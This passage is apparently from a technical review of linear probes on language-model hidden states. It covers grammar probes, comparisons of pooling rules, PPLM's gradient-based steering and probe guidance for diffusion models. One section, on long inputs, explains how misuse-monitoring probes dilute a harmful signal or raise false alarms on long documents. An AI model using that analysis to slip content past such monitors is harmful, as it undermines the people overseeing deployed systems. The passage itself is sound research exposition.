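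Their probe was a logistic regression on the hidden state of the last token, usually the full stop. They used six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, trained a probe on every layer, and kept the layer that did best on held-out damaged sentences, generally one near the middle. They then applied the probe, without retraining, to sentences from linguistic test sets. For comparison, they scored each sentence by the average log-probability that the model gave its tokens. The AUROCs for Gemma-2-9B, the model whose probe transferred best to other languages, were:

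| Test set | Log-probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP (English) | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| CoLA (English) | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| SyntaxGym (English) | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Swedish | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Dutch | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Italian | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Russian | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Japanese | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Chinese | 0.58 | 0.67 |

On the English sets, the probe beat log-probability in all six models. BLiMP consists of matched pairs, such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself". Log-probability did much better when the task was only to pick the better sentence of each pair, though its 75% accuracy was still below the probe's 88%. It does worse when unrelated sentences are scored on one scale, because a correct sentence about an odd subject can be less probable than a common mistake.

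Counting words isn't enough to separate correct sentences from wrong ones in SyntaxGym. "The farmer near the clerks knows many people" and "The farmers near the clerk know many people" are both correct, and swapping their verbs makes both wrong. The correct pair and the wrong pair contain exactly the same words, so a bag-of-words classifier with any weights gives both pairs the same total score. It therefore can't rank both correct sentences above both wrong ones. A linear probe can do so only if the model has combined subject and verb in its hidden states. The probe scored only 0.69 on SyntaxGym, and its success varied by construction. On BLiMP, the AUROC with Gemma-2-9B was 0.96 for agreement between determiners and nouns ("these cats") and 0.86 for agreement between subjects and verbs, but only 0.67 for ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out repeated words.

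Wang and colleagues also checked whether the probe had learned something other than grammar. It did worse than log-probability at telling "The actor won the award" from "The actor won the battle", as a grammar probe should, because both sentences are grammatical and only one is plausible. Its scores had rank correlations of only 0.09 to 0.47 with log-probability on the English sets, and adding log-probability as an input did not consistently improve the probe. The signal was also spread across many neurons. A probe restricted to about ten well-chosen neurons worked well, and even ten random ones carried some information.

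The probe transferred across languages even though it was trained only on damaged English. The transfer was much weaker in Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model, where the probe's advantage over log-probability was 0.01 in Dutch and Italian and zero in Japanese. With the same model, probes trained on one of the other six languages and tested on another reached only 0.49 to 0.60. Wang and colleagues suggest that English dominates these models' training, and therefore their internal representations.

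### What high accuracy establishes

In the main English result, a linear probe on the layer 18 states of Gemma-2-9B ranks a grammatical BLiMP sentence above an ungrammatical one 79% of the time. The probe was trained on artificially damaged sentences but also works on natural errors, so it is unlikely to have only memorised its training task, and the farmer sentences rule out word counts as a full explanation. But Wang and colleagues read the states without altering them, so we can't tell from their results whether the model uses this direction when it generates text. Good performance on these test sets also doesn't guarantee good performance on very different text.

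Many attribute classifiers come with less evidence than this. Madotto and colleagues reported an F1 score of 91 for their PPLM classifiers on news topics, which shows that averaged states predict an article's topic. But without a bag-of-words classifier and an untrained network for comparison, we can't tell how much of that predictive ability comes from the language model.

A classifier that only counts words may be good enough for reranking by topic, since reranking only requires it to judge the model's own finished texts correctly. Steering with the classifier's gradient also requires the model's later computation to respond to the altered states in the intended way.

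## Averaging and its alternatives: how token states become one vector

The studies described so far computed their classifiers' input vectors in different ways. Dathathri and colleagues averaged the states of all tokens, Wang and colleagues used only the last token's state, and Finke and colleagues let each probe learn how to weight the tokens. A method that suits one attribute can hide another, so some apparent limits of linear classifiers may come from averaging instead.

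### The common rules

Most pooling rules compute a weighted average of the token states,

z = a₁ · h₁ + a₂ · h₂ + … + a_T · h_T

with weights that sum to one. The classifier then scores the result as before, s = w · z + b. In the table, sᵢ is the token score w · hᵢ + b.

| Rule | Weight of token i | Signal it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1/T | Spread through the text |
| Last token | 1 for the last token, 0 for the others | Gathered at the end |
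| Maximum | 1 for the token with the highest sᵢ, 0 for the others | Strong on a few tokens |
| Softmax-weighted | exp(β · sᵢ), divided by the sum over all tokens | Between the mean and the maximum |
| Attention | exp(q · hᵢ), divided by the sum over all tokens | At tokens that a learned vector q can pick out |

Last-token pooling uses only the final token's state, so it relies on the model's attention to carry the attribute there. It suits properties that only a finished statement has, such as being true or false. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" becomes false only at its last word. Relying on the final token also makes the method fragile, as Springer and colleagues found when they appended a random token to each sentence.

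In softmax-weighted pooling, β sets how heavily high-scoring tokens are weighted. When β is zero, the result is the plain mean, and as β grows, it approaches the maximum. In the earlier twenty-token text, where a slur scores +9 and every other token scores −1, the mean is −0.5 and the maximum is 9. With β at 0.2, the slur gets 28% of the weight and the text scores 1.8. With β at 1, the slur gets 99.9% of the weight and the text scores 8.99.

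Because this rule bases a token's weight on its score, it gives almost no weight to a token at −9, which is strong evidence against the attribute. Attention pooling avoids this problem by setting the weights with a second vector, q, which is trained together with w. In a hotel review, q might give more weight to words of judgement, and w might separate favourable judgements from unfavourable ones. The second vector adds as many parameters as a state has numbers (1,024 for PPLM's GPT-2), which increases the risk of memorising a small training set. If q is zero, all tokens get equal weight and the rule becomes the mean.

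### Pooling states and pooling scores

The equality between the score of the average state and the average token score holds not only for the plain mean but for any weights that sum to one:

w · (a₁h₁ + … + a_T h_T) + b = a₁s₁ + … + a_T s_T

It holds even for attention pooling. The weights there depend on the text, but once computed they are fixed numbers. The score is no longer a linear function of the states, though, because changing a state also changes the weights.

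"Max pooling" can mean two different rules, depending on whether scoring or pooling comes first. One takes the highest token score, as in the table. The other builds a vector from the largest value of each coordinate over all tokens, then scores that vector. Suppose two tokens have the states (3, 0) and (0, 3), w is (1, −1), and b is zero. The token scores are 3 and −3, so the highest is 3. The coordinate-wise maximum is (3, 3), which scores 0 and is not the state of any token. The second rule also discards strongly negative coordinates, whatever they represent. A poor result for one rule is therefore not evidence against the other.

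The choice of rule would also change how a program steers. Under mean pooling every state gets the same push. If the score is the highest token score, only the token that has it gets a push, and the program makes one strong word stronger while leaving the rest alone. For attention pooling, the gradient of the score at state i is

∂s / ∂hᵢ = aᵢ · w + aᵢ · (sᵢ − s) · q

The first term pushes the state towards the attribute, in proportion to the token's weight. The second term increases the weight of tokens that score above the text as a whole and reduces the weight of those that score below it. A program could therefore make a review score as more positive by moving weight from the complaint to the compliment, without altering either. The plain average prevents this because its weights are fixed, which is an argument for PPLM's simpler rule even where attention pooling detects an attribute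 better.

### Nineteen rules on one benchmark

PoolBench, Agarwal's comparison of pooling rules, is the broadest test of these choices. It covers 17 attributes, 19 rules and three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B), with 37,693 passages from 20 public datasets. Most passages have 300 to 500 tokens. Each attribute has up to 700 training passages that show it and up to 700 that don't. The AUROC comes from five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four fifths of these passages, scores the remaining fifth, and repeats until every passage has been scored.

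Averaged over attributes and models, some of the results were:

| Rule | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mean of four segment means | 0.7799 |
| Weighted by the model's own attention | 0.7702 |
| Mean | 0.7700 |
| Mean of the last 16 tokens | 0.7659 |
| Last token | 0.7640 |
| Coordinate-wise maximum | 0.7475 |
| Weighted towards rare words | 0.6057 |

Agarwal concludes that pooling has a real effect and that the last token, a common default, is not the best choice. But the best-performing rule is nearly the same as the plain mean. It splits a passage into four consecutive segments, averages each one, and then averages the four results. This equals the plain mean when the segments are the same length. A passage of 301 tokens gives segments of 76, 76, 76 and 73 tokens, so each token in the last segment gets about 4% more weight than each of the others.

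The winner leads the plain mean by 0.0099, less than the paper's threshold of about 0.015 for a reliable difference. The plain mean's lead over the last token, 0.0060, is also too small. Only the winner's lead over the last token, 0.0159, exceeds that threshold, and it does so narrowly. The benchmark also uses the layer of each model at which the plain mean worked best, which slightly favors the mean and rules that resemble it.

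The results for single attributes further weaken the evidence for the winning rule. About three fifths of its lead comes from one attribute, "conditionality", which contrasts passages containing words such as "if" with versions rewritten without them. On this attribute, the winning rule had an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.53, which is about chance, and the plain mean had 0.41 to 0.42. Reweighting some tokens by 4% should not change an AUROC by 0.1, so the benchmark's code may differ from the paper's description. For example, it may keep the four segment means side by side, which would preserve some information about order.

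A score of 0.41 is also odd because it is worse than guessing. Under the plain mean, six attributes fell below 0.5: conditionality, causation, contrast, hedging, legal formality and density of negation. Agarwal takes the lowest scores as a sign that the models' states lack this information. However, the passages without these attributes are rewritten copies of the passages with them. If the random split puts one copy in the training set and the other in the test set, the classifier has already seen nearly the same text with the opposite label, and will tend to repeat that label. This would push the AUROC below 0.5 even if the states contained the attribute. (A seventh attribute with rewritten copies, frustration, scored about 0.87, perhaps because the rewriting changed more of the text.) PoolBench's negative result on negation is therefore weak evidence that the models' states lack this information.

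Another six attributes were so easy to classify that they could not distinguish good rules from adequate ones. With Llama and Gemma, almost any average over a whole passage scored above 0.99 on them. The passages with a bureaucratic style come from US legislation and those without it from Yelp reviews, while those with an academic tone come from scientific abstracts and those without it from Reddit posts. For planning, a single state from the start of the passage gave a perfect score with both models. That state cannot depend on later words, so the openings of the passages must be enough to identify the label.

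The five attributes that remain as a fair test are toxicity, deference, frustration, film-review sentiment and numerical precision. With Gemma, their average AUROC is 0.918 for the plain mean, 0.919 for the winning rule and 0.883 for the last token. The winning rule's advantage over the plain mean is now only 0.001, but these results support averaging over the whole passage more strongly than the overall figures do.

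The advantage is not consistent, however. Agarwal reports that on attributes of medium difficulty the winning rule beat the last token by 0.042 to 0.113 for each attribute and model, but the paper's detailed results contradict this. With Llama, the gap was 0.075 for toxicity and only 0.007 for frustration, and on film reviews the last token won by 0.037. These Llama results also show how the best rule depends on the attribute:

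| Attribute | Last token | Mean of last 4 | Mean | Coordinate-wise maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | 0.934 | 0.911 | 0.878 | 0.839 |
| Toxicity | 0.834 | 0.846 | 0.905 | 0.775 |
| Frustration | 0.870 | 0.875 | 0.874 | 0.809 |
| Numerical precision | 0.963 | 0.962 | 0.977 | 0.993 |

For numerical precision, the passages with the attribute are scientific abstracts and those without it are news texts containing no digits. A few tokens are enough to tell the two apart, and taking the maximum works best. For toxicity, where the passages are much shorter, the mean clearly beats the last token. With Gemma, giving more weight to rare words worked best for toxicity (0.934) but came second to last over the full set of attributes. This may be because slurs are rare words, while an academic tone also depends on common ones.

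With Llama, film-review sentiment was easiest to detect at the end of the text, and AUROC fell as the average included more earlier tokens. Reviewers often finish with a verdict, and the last states can draw on everything before them. But with Gemma, the mean did better than the last token, with an AUROC of 0.922 versus 0.905. The benchmark used Llama's last layer and a Gemma layer about two thirds of the way up. The signal's position therefore depends on the model and the layer as well as the text.

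The paper also compares ways of building the direction w and finds that this choice matters far more than pooling, with a gap of 0.15 between methods compared with 0.016 between pooling rules. The 0.15 gap is between the mean difference (0.737) and RepE (0.591), a related method that rescales the difference within each pair of passages. Logistic regression, PPLM's method, scored 0.731, only 0.006 below the mean difference, which is a smaller gap than those between many of the pooling rules.

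PoolBench is the work of a single independent researcher, and given these inconsistencies its small differences need confirmation by someone else. What it does support is modest: on passages of a few hundred tokens, the plain mean detects most attributes about as well as more elaborate rules do. (All the rules steered the models weakly.)

### Results in favour of other rules

Several studies have found other methods better than taking the mean or the maximum over tokens. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested three instruction-tuned models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They used true and false answers to questions from a truthfulness test to study truthfulness, and 2,000 Yelp reviews to study sentiment. For both attributes in all three models, the last token's state separated the labels better than the maximum over tokens.

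The comparison is biased towards the last token, because Sadeghi and Becker computed their directions from last-token states. Such a direction captures how positive and negative reviews differ at the last token. States at other positions have different averages and vary in different ways, so a name or number in the middle of a review may score high for reasons unrelated to sentiment, and the maximum would then select that token. A classifier trained with the maximum could learn not to score such tokens highly, so a fair comparison would fit a new direction for each rule.

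The texts also favoured the last token. The last token of a complete answer comes after the part needed to judge whether the answer is true. PoolBench's passages, by contrast, are mostly fixed-size windows cut from longer documents, so their last token can fall mid-sentence, where the model is predicting an object or a preposition.

Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, trained linear probes to find sentences about environmental, social or governance matters in company reports, with 2,000 labelled sentences for each topic. They used four models of 8 to 31 billion parameters and compared the last token's state with the mean and the maximum across tokens. The maximum gave the most accurate social and governance probes (92.2% and 86.4%), while the last token gave the most accurate environmental probe (95.1%).

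Averaging can dilute a signal only slightly in a single sentence, but whether the sentence expresses a concept can depend on one term, such as "shareholders", which would favour the maximum. Hazenoot and colleagues also gave the last token an advantage by putting every sentence inside a fixed piece of text that pointed the model towards the concept. This made the model more likely to gather the relevant information as it processed the text.

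These wins are narrow. Each is the best result from twelve combinations of model and rule, and the 95% confidence intervals extend 1.0 to 1.6 percentage points either way. On governance, a classifier that only counted words and word pairs reached 85.6%, less than one point below the best probe, so no pooling rule could have shown much advantage there. On environmental and social sentences, word counts reached 88.3% and 86.5%, and the models' states added six to seven points.

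Hazenoot and colleagues also assembled paragraphs from sentences with and without a concept and checked whether the score rose with the number of concept sentences. The probes' mean-pooled score followed this number better than the score from a competing method for finding concept directions. Averaging should make the score rise steadily. If tokens average +2 in concept sentences and −1 in the others, and all sentences are equally long, a paragraph of five sentences with k concept sentences scores −1 + 0.6k. The highest token score would hardly distinguish one concept sentence from five. Averaging is therefore better suited to measuring how much of a report concerns the environment than to detecting whether the report mentions it at all.

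Two earlier studies fit this pattern. Yao and colleagues found that, in deeper layers, rhetorical questions were easier to identify from the last token than from the average, and a question's purpose is often clear only once the question is complete. Finke and colleagues had poor results with plain averaging on children's stories, where a theme or narrative device may appear in only a few places.

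### Long inputs

None of these tests covers texts of many thousands of tokens, but a probe that monitors a deployed model for misuse has to handle them, because users paste in whole documents and have long conversations. Averaging fails on such texts, as the algebra predicts, but the other rules also have problems. The next table shows the score of a text in which one slur scores +9 and every other token scores −1, with β = 1 for the softmax-weighted rule.

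| Tokens | Mean | Softmax-weighted | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.50 | 8.99 | 9 |
| 200 | −0.95 | 8.91 | 9 |
| 2,000 | −1.00 | 8.17 | 9 |
| 20,000 | −1.00 | 4.24 | 9 |
| 200,000 | −1.00 | −0.01 | 9 |

The softmax-weighted score and attention pooling both hold up as texts get longer, then collapse when the tiny weights on thousands of other tokens add up. If q · h is larger by g at the important token than at all the others, that token's weight falls to one half when the number of other tokens reaches e to the power g. A gap of 5 gives it 89% of the weight in a text of 20 tokens, but less than 5% in a text of 3,000. Training on short texts does little to widen the gap, since 89% is already enough to classify them correctly. The probe can therefore perform very well in development but fail on long documents.

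Taking the maximum doesn't dilute the signal, but it causes more false alarms in longer texts. Suppose that the token scores of harmless text are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the program flags any text with a token scoring above 3. About one harmless token in 32,000 exceeds this threshold by chance, so the program flags 0.6% of harmless texts of 200 tokens and 47% of harmless texts of 20,000 tokens. Real token scores are not independent, so the exact figures will differ, but every additional token is another chance for a false alarm. Raising the threshold for long texts reduces false alarms but makes the program miss weaker signals.

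Averaging over short windows and then taking the highest window average is a compromise. A threatening sentence of ten tokens whose scores average about +1, in an otherwise harmless document of 20,000 tokens, raises the plain mean by only 0.001. The maximum doesn't reveal it either, because the sentence's highest token will probably score about 2.5, while the highest of the harmless tokens will score about 3. But averages over ten harmless tokens have a standard deviation of 0.32, compared with 1 for single tokens. The window that covers the threat averages +1, more than six of these standard deviations above the usual −1, so it stands out. The window's length has to match the signal's, though. For the lone slur, a window of ten tokens averages only 0, and the plain maximum would have worked better.

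## Turning the classifier's gradient into text

To steer a language model, a program has to convert the classifier's score for a whole text into new next-token probabilities. PPLM does this by using the gradient of log p(a|x) to alter the stored keys and values before generating each token. The gradient with respect to each hidden state in the average is (1 − p) · w / T, but getting the gradient for the keys and values requires backpropagating through most of the transformer. The program also has to decide how far it can move along the gradient without ruining the text.

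### From one token to the next

Suppose that the text so far is "The soup was" and the target is positive sentiment. Dathathri and colleagues write H for the stored keys and values, which at this point cover "The" and "soup", and ΔH for the change to them. To choose the fourth token, the program takes these steps:

1. It runs the unaltered model on the three tokens and keeps the next-token probabilities, here called P₀.
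2. It runs the model on "was" with H + ΔH in place of H, where ΔH starts at zero. This gives provisional next-token probabilities, P₁.
3. It multiplies the input vector of every token in the vocabulary by that token's probability in P₁ and adds up the results. It feeds this blend into the model as though it were the fourth token.
4. It averages the top-layer states of the three real tokens and the blend, and the classifier turns the average into log p(a|x).
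5. It works backwards through the calculation to find how each number in ΔH affects log p(a|x), then changes ΔH by a small step that raises it.
6. It goes back to step 2 with the new ΔH, until it has made 3 to 10 such updates.
7. It runs the model on "was" with the final H + ΔH, mixes the resulting probabilities with P₀, and draws the next token.

For the fifth token, the program starts a new ΔH at zero but adds it to the keys and values it has already altered. Changes to the early tokens therefore accumulate as the text grows, and Dathathri and colleagues describe them as "gradual reinterpretations of the past". The program recomputes P₀ from the actual words each time, so P₀ is always the unsteered model's prediction after the same text.

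Madotto, Molino and Liu (2019) explain in *Controlling Text Generation with Plug and Play Language Models* that PPLM uses gradients because generating random texts until one was about politics might take exponentially long. PPLM instead approximates a Langevin sampler, a procedure that follows a gradient while adding random noise. The version that inspired PPLM also accepts or rejects each move by a rule that keeps the samples' probabilities correct. Uber's released script, *run_pplm.py* (2019), has no such rule and adds no noise to ΔH, so all the randomness comes from drawing tokens. The texts are therefore not exact samples from p(x) · p(a|x), the formula that motivates the procedure.

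### Why the program scores a blend

The program can't calculate a useful gradient through a drawn token, because a tiny change in H usually leaves the token unchanged and occasionally replaces it with a different one. The blend, however, changes smoothly with H. If the input vectors of "delicious" and "bland" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the blend is (0.6, 0.4). Raising the probability of "delicious" to 0.61 moves the blend to (0.61, 0.39).

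Dathathri and colleagues considered two standard techniques for this problem, REINFORCE and the Gumbel-softmax trick, but decided that both would slow convergence. They also decided against searching for the single next token with the highest score, because this would make the texts less varied and could make them degenerate.

The blend gives a biased estimate of the expected score. To compute that score exactly, the program would have to run the model once for each of the 50,257 possible next tokens and average the results. Running the model once on the blend would give the same result only if the model were linear, which it isn't. GPT-2 also never received a mixture of "delicious" and "bland" in training, so its state for such an input may not resemble its state for either word.

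In Uber's script, the gradient reaches the keys and values only through the blend. The real tokens' states count towards the average, but the program treats them as constants. It also computes the blend's state with the unaltered keys and values. A change to the keys and values can therefore raise the score only by changing the probabilities of the next token. This stops the program from raising the score by distorting the hidden states while the model goes on writing the same words, though the words that raise the score may still be the wrong ones.

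By default, the script looks only one token ahead. It has an option to look further, in which the model predicts a second blend from the first, and so on, but each blend would add its own error.

### The update rule

With g for the gradient of log p(a|x) with respect to ΔH, each update is

ΔH ← ΔH + α · g / ‖g‖^γ

Each step has length α · ‖g‖^(1−γ), where the step size α sets the strength of the steering, ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient g, and the exponent γ determines how much that length matters. The program calculates ‖g‖ separately for each layer.

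For the sentiment classifier, γ is 1, so the step has length α regardless of the gradient's size. Any factor that multiplies the whole gradient, including 1/T, therefore cancels. Without the normalisation, and with everything else equal, updates to a 200-token text would be a tenth as large as updates to a 20-token text, and the steering would weaken as the text grew.

Length still has some effect after normalisation, because the keys and values of all tokens in a layer share one step. If the program spreads a step of 0.03 evenly over 10 tokens, it moves each token's keys and values by 0.03/√10, or 0.0095. With 100 tokens, it moves each by 0.003. For T tokens, the change per token is proportional to 1/√T instead of 1/T. Attention can add up many small changes, so a smaller change per token doesn't necessarily mean a weaker effect on the next word.

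The factor 1 − p also cancels. An ordinary gradient step shrinks as a text becomes more clearly positive and p approaches 1. At p = 0.99 it would be a fiftieth of its size at p = 0.5. Under PPLM's rule both steps have the same length, so the steering stays just as strong after the text has reached the target. This may be one reason why a steered text about chicken describes it as "wonderfully moist, perfectly delicious, superbly fresh".

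Word lists need a different rule because a topic word doesn't have to appear at every step. Dathathri and colleagues divide by the largest gradient norm so far instead of the current one, and set γ to 1.5. If the current gradient is a tenth as long as the longest one, its step is a tenth as long as the longest gradient's would be. The program therefore takes larger steps where a word from the list could plausibly come next and smaller ones elsewhere. With the sentiment classifier, there is no such adjustment, so the steps are as long before "was" as before the adjective that decides whether the review is positive.

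### Two restraints on the steering

Dathathri and colleagues expected this procedure, if left unchecked, to produce fooling examples like those Nguyen and colleagues had found with images. The classifier has learned to separate only texts that people wrote. Its score is linear, so it keeps rising along w far beyond any average that a sensible text could have. Averaging also doesn't discourage repetition. If "great" has a token score of +4 and most other words are near zero, the highest-scoring text contains only "great". According to Madotto, Molino and Liu, optimising for positivity alone can produce strings such as "great great great great great".

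One restraint is a KL term inside the update. The program follows the gradient of

log p(a|x) − 0.01 · KL(P₁ ‖ P₀)

so it gives up some of the classifier's score to keep the altered probabilities near the unaltered ones. The order of the two distributions matters. If steering lifts a token from a probability of 0.0001 to 0.1, this token contributes 0.1 · ln(1,000) = 0.69 to the divergence. If steering lowers a token from 0.1 to 0.0001, the contribution is about −0.0007. The KL term therefore discourages words that the model would hardly ever use, and has little objection to the loss of ordinary ones.

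With a weight of 0.01, the KL term adds little to the loss. Even a divergence of 5 adds only 0.05, which the program can offset by raising p from 0.50 to 0.53. But the KL term has more influence on the direction of the updates in a long text than in a short one, because the gradient of the classifier's part contains the factor 1/T and the gradient of the KL term does not. At 100 tokens, 1/T is also 0.01. The program adds the two gradients before normalising, so every step has the same length but the gradients keep their relative sizes. The KL term also gains influence as p approaches 1, because the classifier's part shrinks with 1 − p. The updates then increasingly lead back towards the original model, which partly compensates for the constant step length.

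The other restraint applies to the final probabilities. The program multiplies powers of the altered and unaltered probabilities, with exponents that sum to one, and rescales the results so that they sum to one as well:

P ∝ P₁^0.8 · P₀^0.2

Dathathri and colleagues found that exponents of 0.8 to 0.95 on the altered distribution worked well. Suppose that the text so far is "The soup was great" and that there are three candidates for the next token. Strong steering has made a second "great" the most likely one:

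| Next token | Unaltered | Altered | Mixed, exponent 0.95 | Mixed, exponent 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| and | 0.7000 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| but | 0.2999 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| great | 0.0001 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.18 |

With an exponent of 0.8, the product for "great" is 0.6^0.8 · 0.0001^0.2 = 0.105. The products for "and" and "but" are 0.355 and 0.125, and dividing 0.105 by the sum of all three gives 0.18. A weighted average of 80% altered and 20% unaltered would give "great" 0.48. Multiplication lowers the probability more because a very small value in either distribution pulls the product down, and a token with zero probability under the original model stays at zero. But at 0.95, the exponent used for sentiment, the repetition is still the most likely outcome.

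After mixing, the program keeps only the ten most likely tokens and draws from those. This is a common way to avoid strange words in unsteered generation, but here it also limits the classifier, because the program can't choose a token, however high its score, until steering has brought it into the top ten.

These restraints are weakest against repetition that has already started. P₀ is computed from the text so far, including any words steering added. After "experiment experiment experiment", the unsteered model also predicts another "experiment", so neither the KL term nor the mixing stops the repetition. In a series of samples that began with "The potato" and used a list of science words, the text stayed fluent up to a step size of 0.04 and collapsed into repeating "experiment" at 0.05 and above. In another published sample, the same collapse happened at 0.03.

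### Settings and practical fixes

Dathathri and colleagues used these settings for their main experiments:

| Setting | Sentiment classifier | Toxicity classifier | Topic word lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates per token | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Step size α | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Exponent γ | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| KL weight | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mixing exponent | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 (0.8 for religion) |
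| Texts to choose from | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Minimum variety | 0.9 | none | 0.85 |

Steering for sentiment uses the largest steps and the loosest mixing. Ten steps of 0.03 can move a layer's keys and values by up to 0.3 for each new token.

The last row of the table refers to a filter for repetitive texts, which is necessary because the classifier might well prefer them. For each text, the program counts the different words, pairs of words and triples of words, divides each count by the length of the text, and averages the three results. A passage of 50 words with 40 different words, 48 different pairs out of 49 and no repeated triples gets about 0.91 and passes. Fifty copies of "science" get 0.02. The program discards texts below the threshold and keeps the remaining text with the highest classifier score.

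Another remedy is to stop the updates early. Dathathri and colleagues compared altering H at every step with altering it for only the first 20 tokens. Given the opening "The potato chip experiment", the model repeated itself endlessly when they altered H at every step. When they stopped after 20 tokens, it wrote an odd but grammatical passage about how the body converts food. The early updates still influence later tokens because the altered keys and values remain in memory and the steered words remain in the text.

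With a classifier, the program updates the keys and values of the whole text so far. Dathathri and colleagues found that, with word lists, updating only those of the five most recent tokens gave more fluent passages. This also takes less computation, and each token's keys and values change at most five times. However, Uber's script appears to select the first five tokens of the text instead of the last five, because its mask is five ones followed by zeros and the positions run from oldest to newest. The published results may not have this problem, as the researchers keep the code for the paper in a separate folder.

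Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues also warn in the notes to their code that the main folder contains a different language model and classifier from those in the paper, and that the best settings for these differ from the published ones by roughly a factor of five. A researcher who used the published settings with the released models would therefore be testing a badly tuned version of PPLM. One programmer left a reminder in the script to check that the model rescales the top-layer states the same way during steering as during classifier training. If it does not, the classifier scores inputs that differ systematically from those it was trained on.

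For repetitive output, the notes recommend smaller steps, a larger KL weight, a lower mixing exponent or an earlier stop. All four weaken the steering, so a user has to balance steering against repetition by trial and error for each model and attribute.

### What the updates cost

A language model normally needs one forward pass per token. In Uber's script, each update takes two forward passes, one for the current token and one for the blend, and one backward pass through both. Ten updates take 20 forward passes and 10 backward passes. The script also needs an unaltered forward pass and a final one, and if it chooses the best of ten texts, it repeats all of this for each text.

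In *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation*, Li, Thickstun and colleagues (2022) found that PPLM took about 80 minutes to generate 50 samples with 30 updates per token. That is about 1.5 seconds per token if each sample had 64 tokens, the length of the diffusion model's texts. FUDGE, which leaves the hidden states alone and uses a classifier to reweight the probabilities of the next token, took 50 seconds.

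The comparison overstates the difference between the algorithms. Li and colleagues ran FUDGE on many samples at once but PPLM on one at a time, although PPLM can also be batched, and Dathathri and colleagues generated their samples in batches of ten. Li and colleagues also used 30 updates, three times as many as Dathathri and colleagues used for sentiment. With ten updates, the time would probably fall to less than half an hour. FUDGE still has an advantage because it needs no backward pass through the language model.

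Madotto and colleagues judged PPLM too slow for live conversation, so they used it to generate replies in advance, then trained adapters, small extra modules in each layer, to produce similar replies directly. Each attribute has its own adapter, which adds less than 1.5% to the model's parameters and needs no gradients while the chatbot is running. The adapters' replies also matched the requested attribute more often than PPLM's did. But each new attribute requires a batch of PPLM texts and a training run, which makes this method much less convenient than plugging in a classifier.

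### Guiding diffusion language models

PPLM generates one word at a time and can't go back to change a bad one. Diffusion language models work on all positions at once. In Li and colleagues' version, the model starts with a random vector for every position, removes the noise in 200 or more steps, and then converts each vector into the nearest word. Because the vectors stay continuous until the end, a program can move them along a classifier's gradient without having to represent each position as a blend of tokens.

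Li and colleagues did this with three gradient updates per diffusion step, and their method took about 80 seconds for 50 samples. They trained the classifier on the noisy vectors themselves, so it learned from the same kind of input that it would score during generation. Their objective closely resembles PPLM's:

λ · log p(less noisy vectors | noisier vectors) + log p(attribute | less noisy vectors)

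The λ term keeps the result plausible under the language model. Li and colleagues tried weights between 0.0005 and 0.1, a range that includes PPLM's 0.01. Similar methods for images had left this term out, but they found it essential for fluent text. This supports Dathathri and colleagues' choice to include a restraint in PPLM, even though the two language models generate text in very different ways.

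In September 2026, researchers at Apple and Caltech went a step further and removed the gradient from generation. Dilip, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How to Guide Your Language Flow*, present "probe guidance" for diffusion language models. They leave the main model unchanged and train a small neural network on the hidden states of one of its early layers. At each position, the network tries to predict the finished, noise-free text. Because it sees only early states and cannot exchange information between positions, it predicts worse than the full model. The program then moves the full model's prediction further away from the probe's:

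guided = full + (λ − 1) · (full − probe)

If the full model predicts 2.0 for one number in a vector and the probe predicts 1.5, the guided value is 2.5 when λ is 2. When λ is 1, it is 2.0, the full model's prediction. The difference between a good prediction and a poor one is meant to show the direction of improvement, so a larger step in that direction should give better text. Earlier methods got the poor prediction from a second model, which required a second full run at every step. The probe uses states that the full model has already computed, so it adds only about 2% to the computation.

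Dilip and colleagues tested this on ELF-L, a 652-million-parameter model. They measured the perplexity of its texts with a version of GPT-2, and compared texts with the same variety of words because repetition lowers perplexity. When the variety was close to that of the model's training data, guidance reduced perplexity from 38 to 23. The guided text still contains nonsense, such as "more wealthy low-income families" in a sample about taxes.

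The probe guides text best when it is fairly poor at prediction. A probe on a late layer predicts almost the same thing as the full model, so the difference that guides the text disappears. But not every weak predictor helps. On FLM-B, a smaller model, a probe of the same width as the model lowered perplexity from 79 to 65, while a narrower probe raised it to 86. When Dilip and colleagues replaced the probe with an earlier snapshot of the main model, guidance worked only with snapshots from the phase of training in which the model still repeated phrases. They conclude that guidance pulls the text away from this kind of repetition. PPLM's restraints don't do this, since they only keep the text near the model's usual predictions, which can themselves become repetitive.

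In both probe guidance and PPLM, the language model stays frozen, a much smaller network reads its hidden states, and one number sets the strength of the intervention. But the probe in probe guidance is nonlinear and makes a separate prediction at every position, so it avoids the weaknesses of averaging. It also needs no labelled texts, because its target is the text itself.

The most important difference is that PPLM moves the text towards a higher classifier score for a chosen attribute, whereas the program using the probe moves the text away from the probe's poor guess at it. This improves quality in general but gives the user no control over sentiment or topic. Steering sentiment with the same formula would require a probe whose predictions differed from the full model's mainly in sentiment, which Dilip and colleagues did not test. They also point out that diffusion language models of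 this type still perform worse than ordinary ones, and that nobody fully understands why guidance works.

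## How much control over sentiment, topic and toxicity was measured

PPLM uses its classifier both to compute gradient updates and to rerank ten finished texts, so a good result for the whole system could come from either. To separate their effects, Dathathri and colleagues compared unsteered GPT-2, GPT-2 with reranking only, GPT-2 with gradient updates only, and the full system.

### The sentiment experiment

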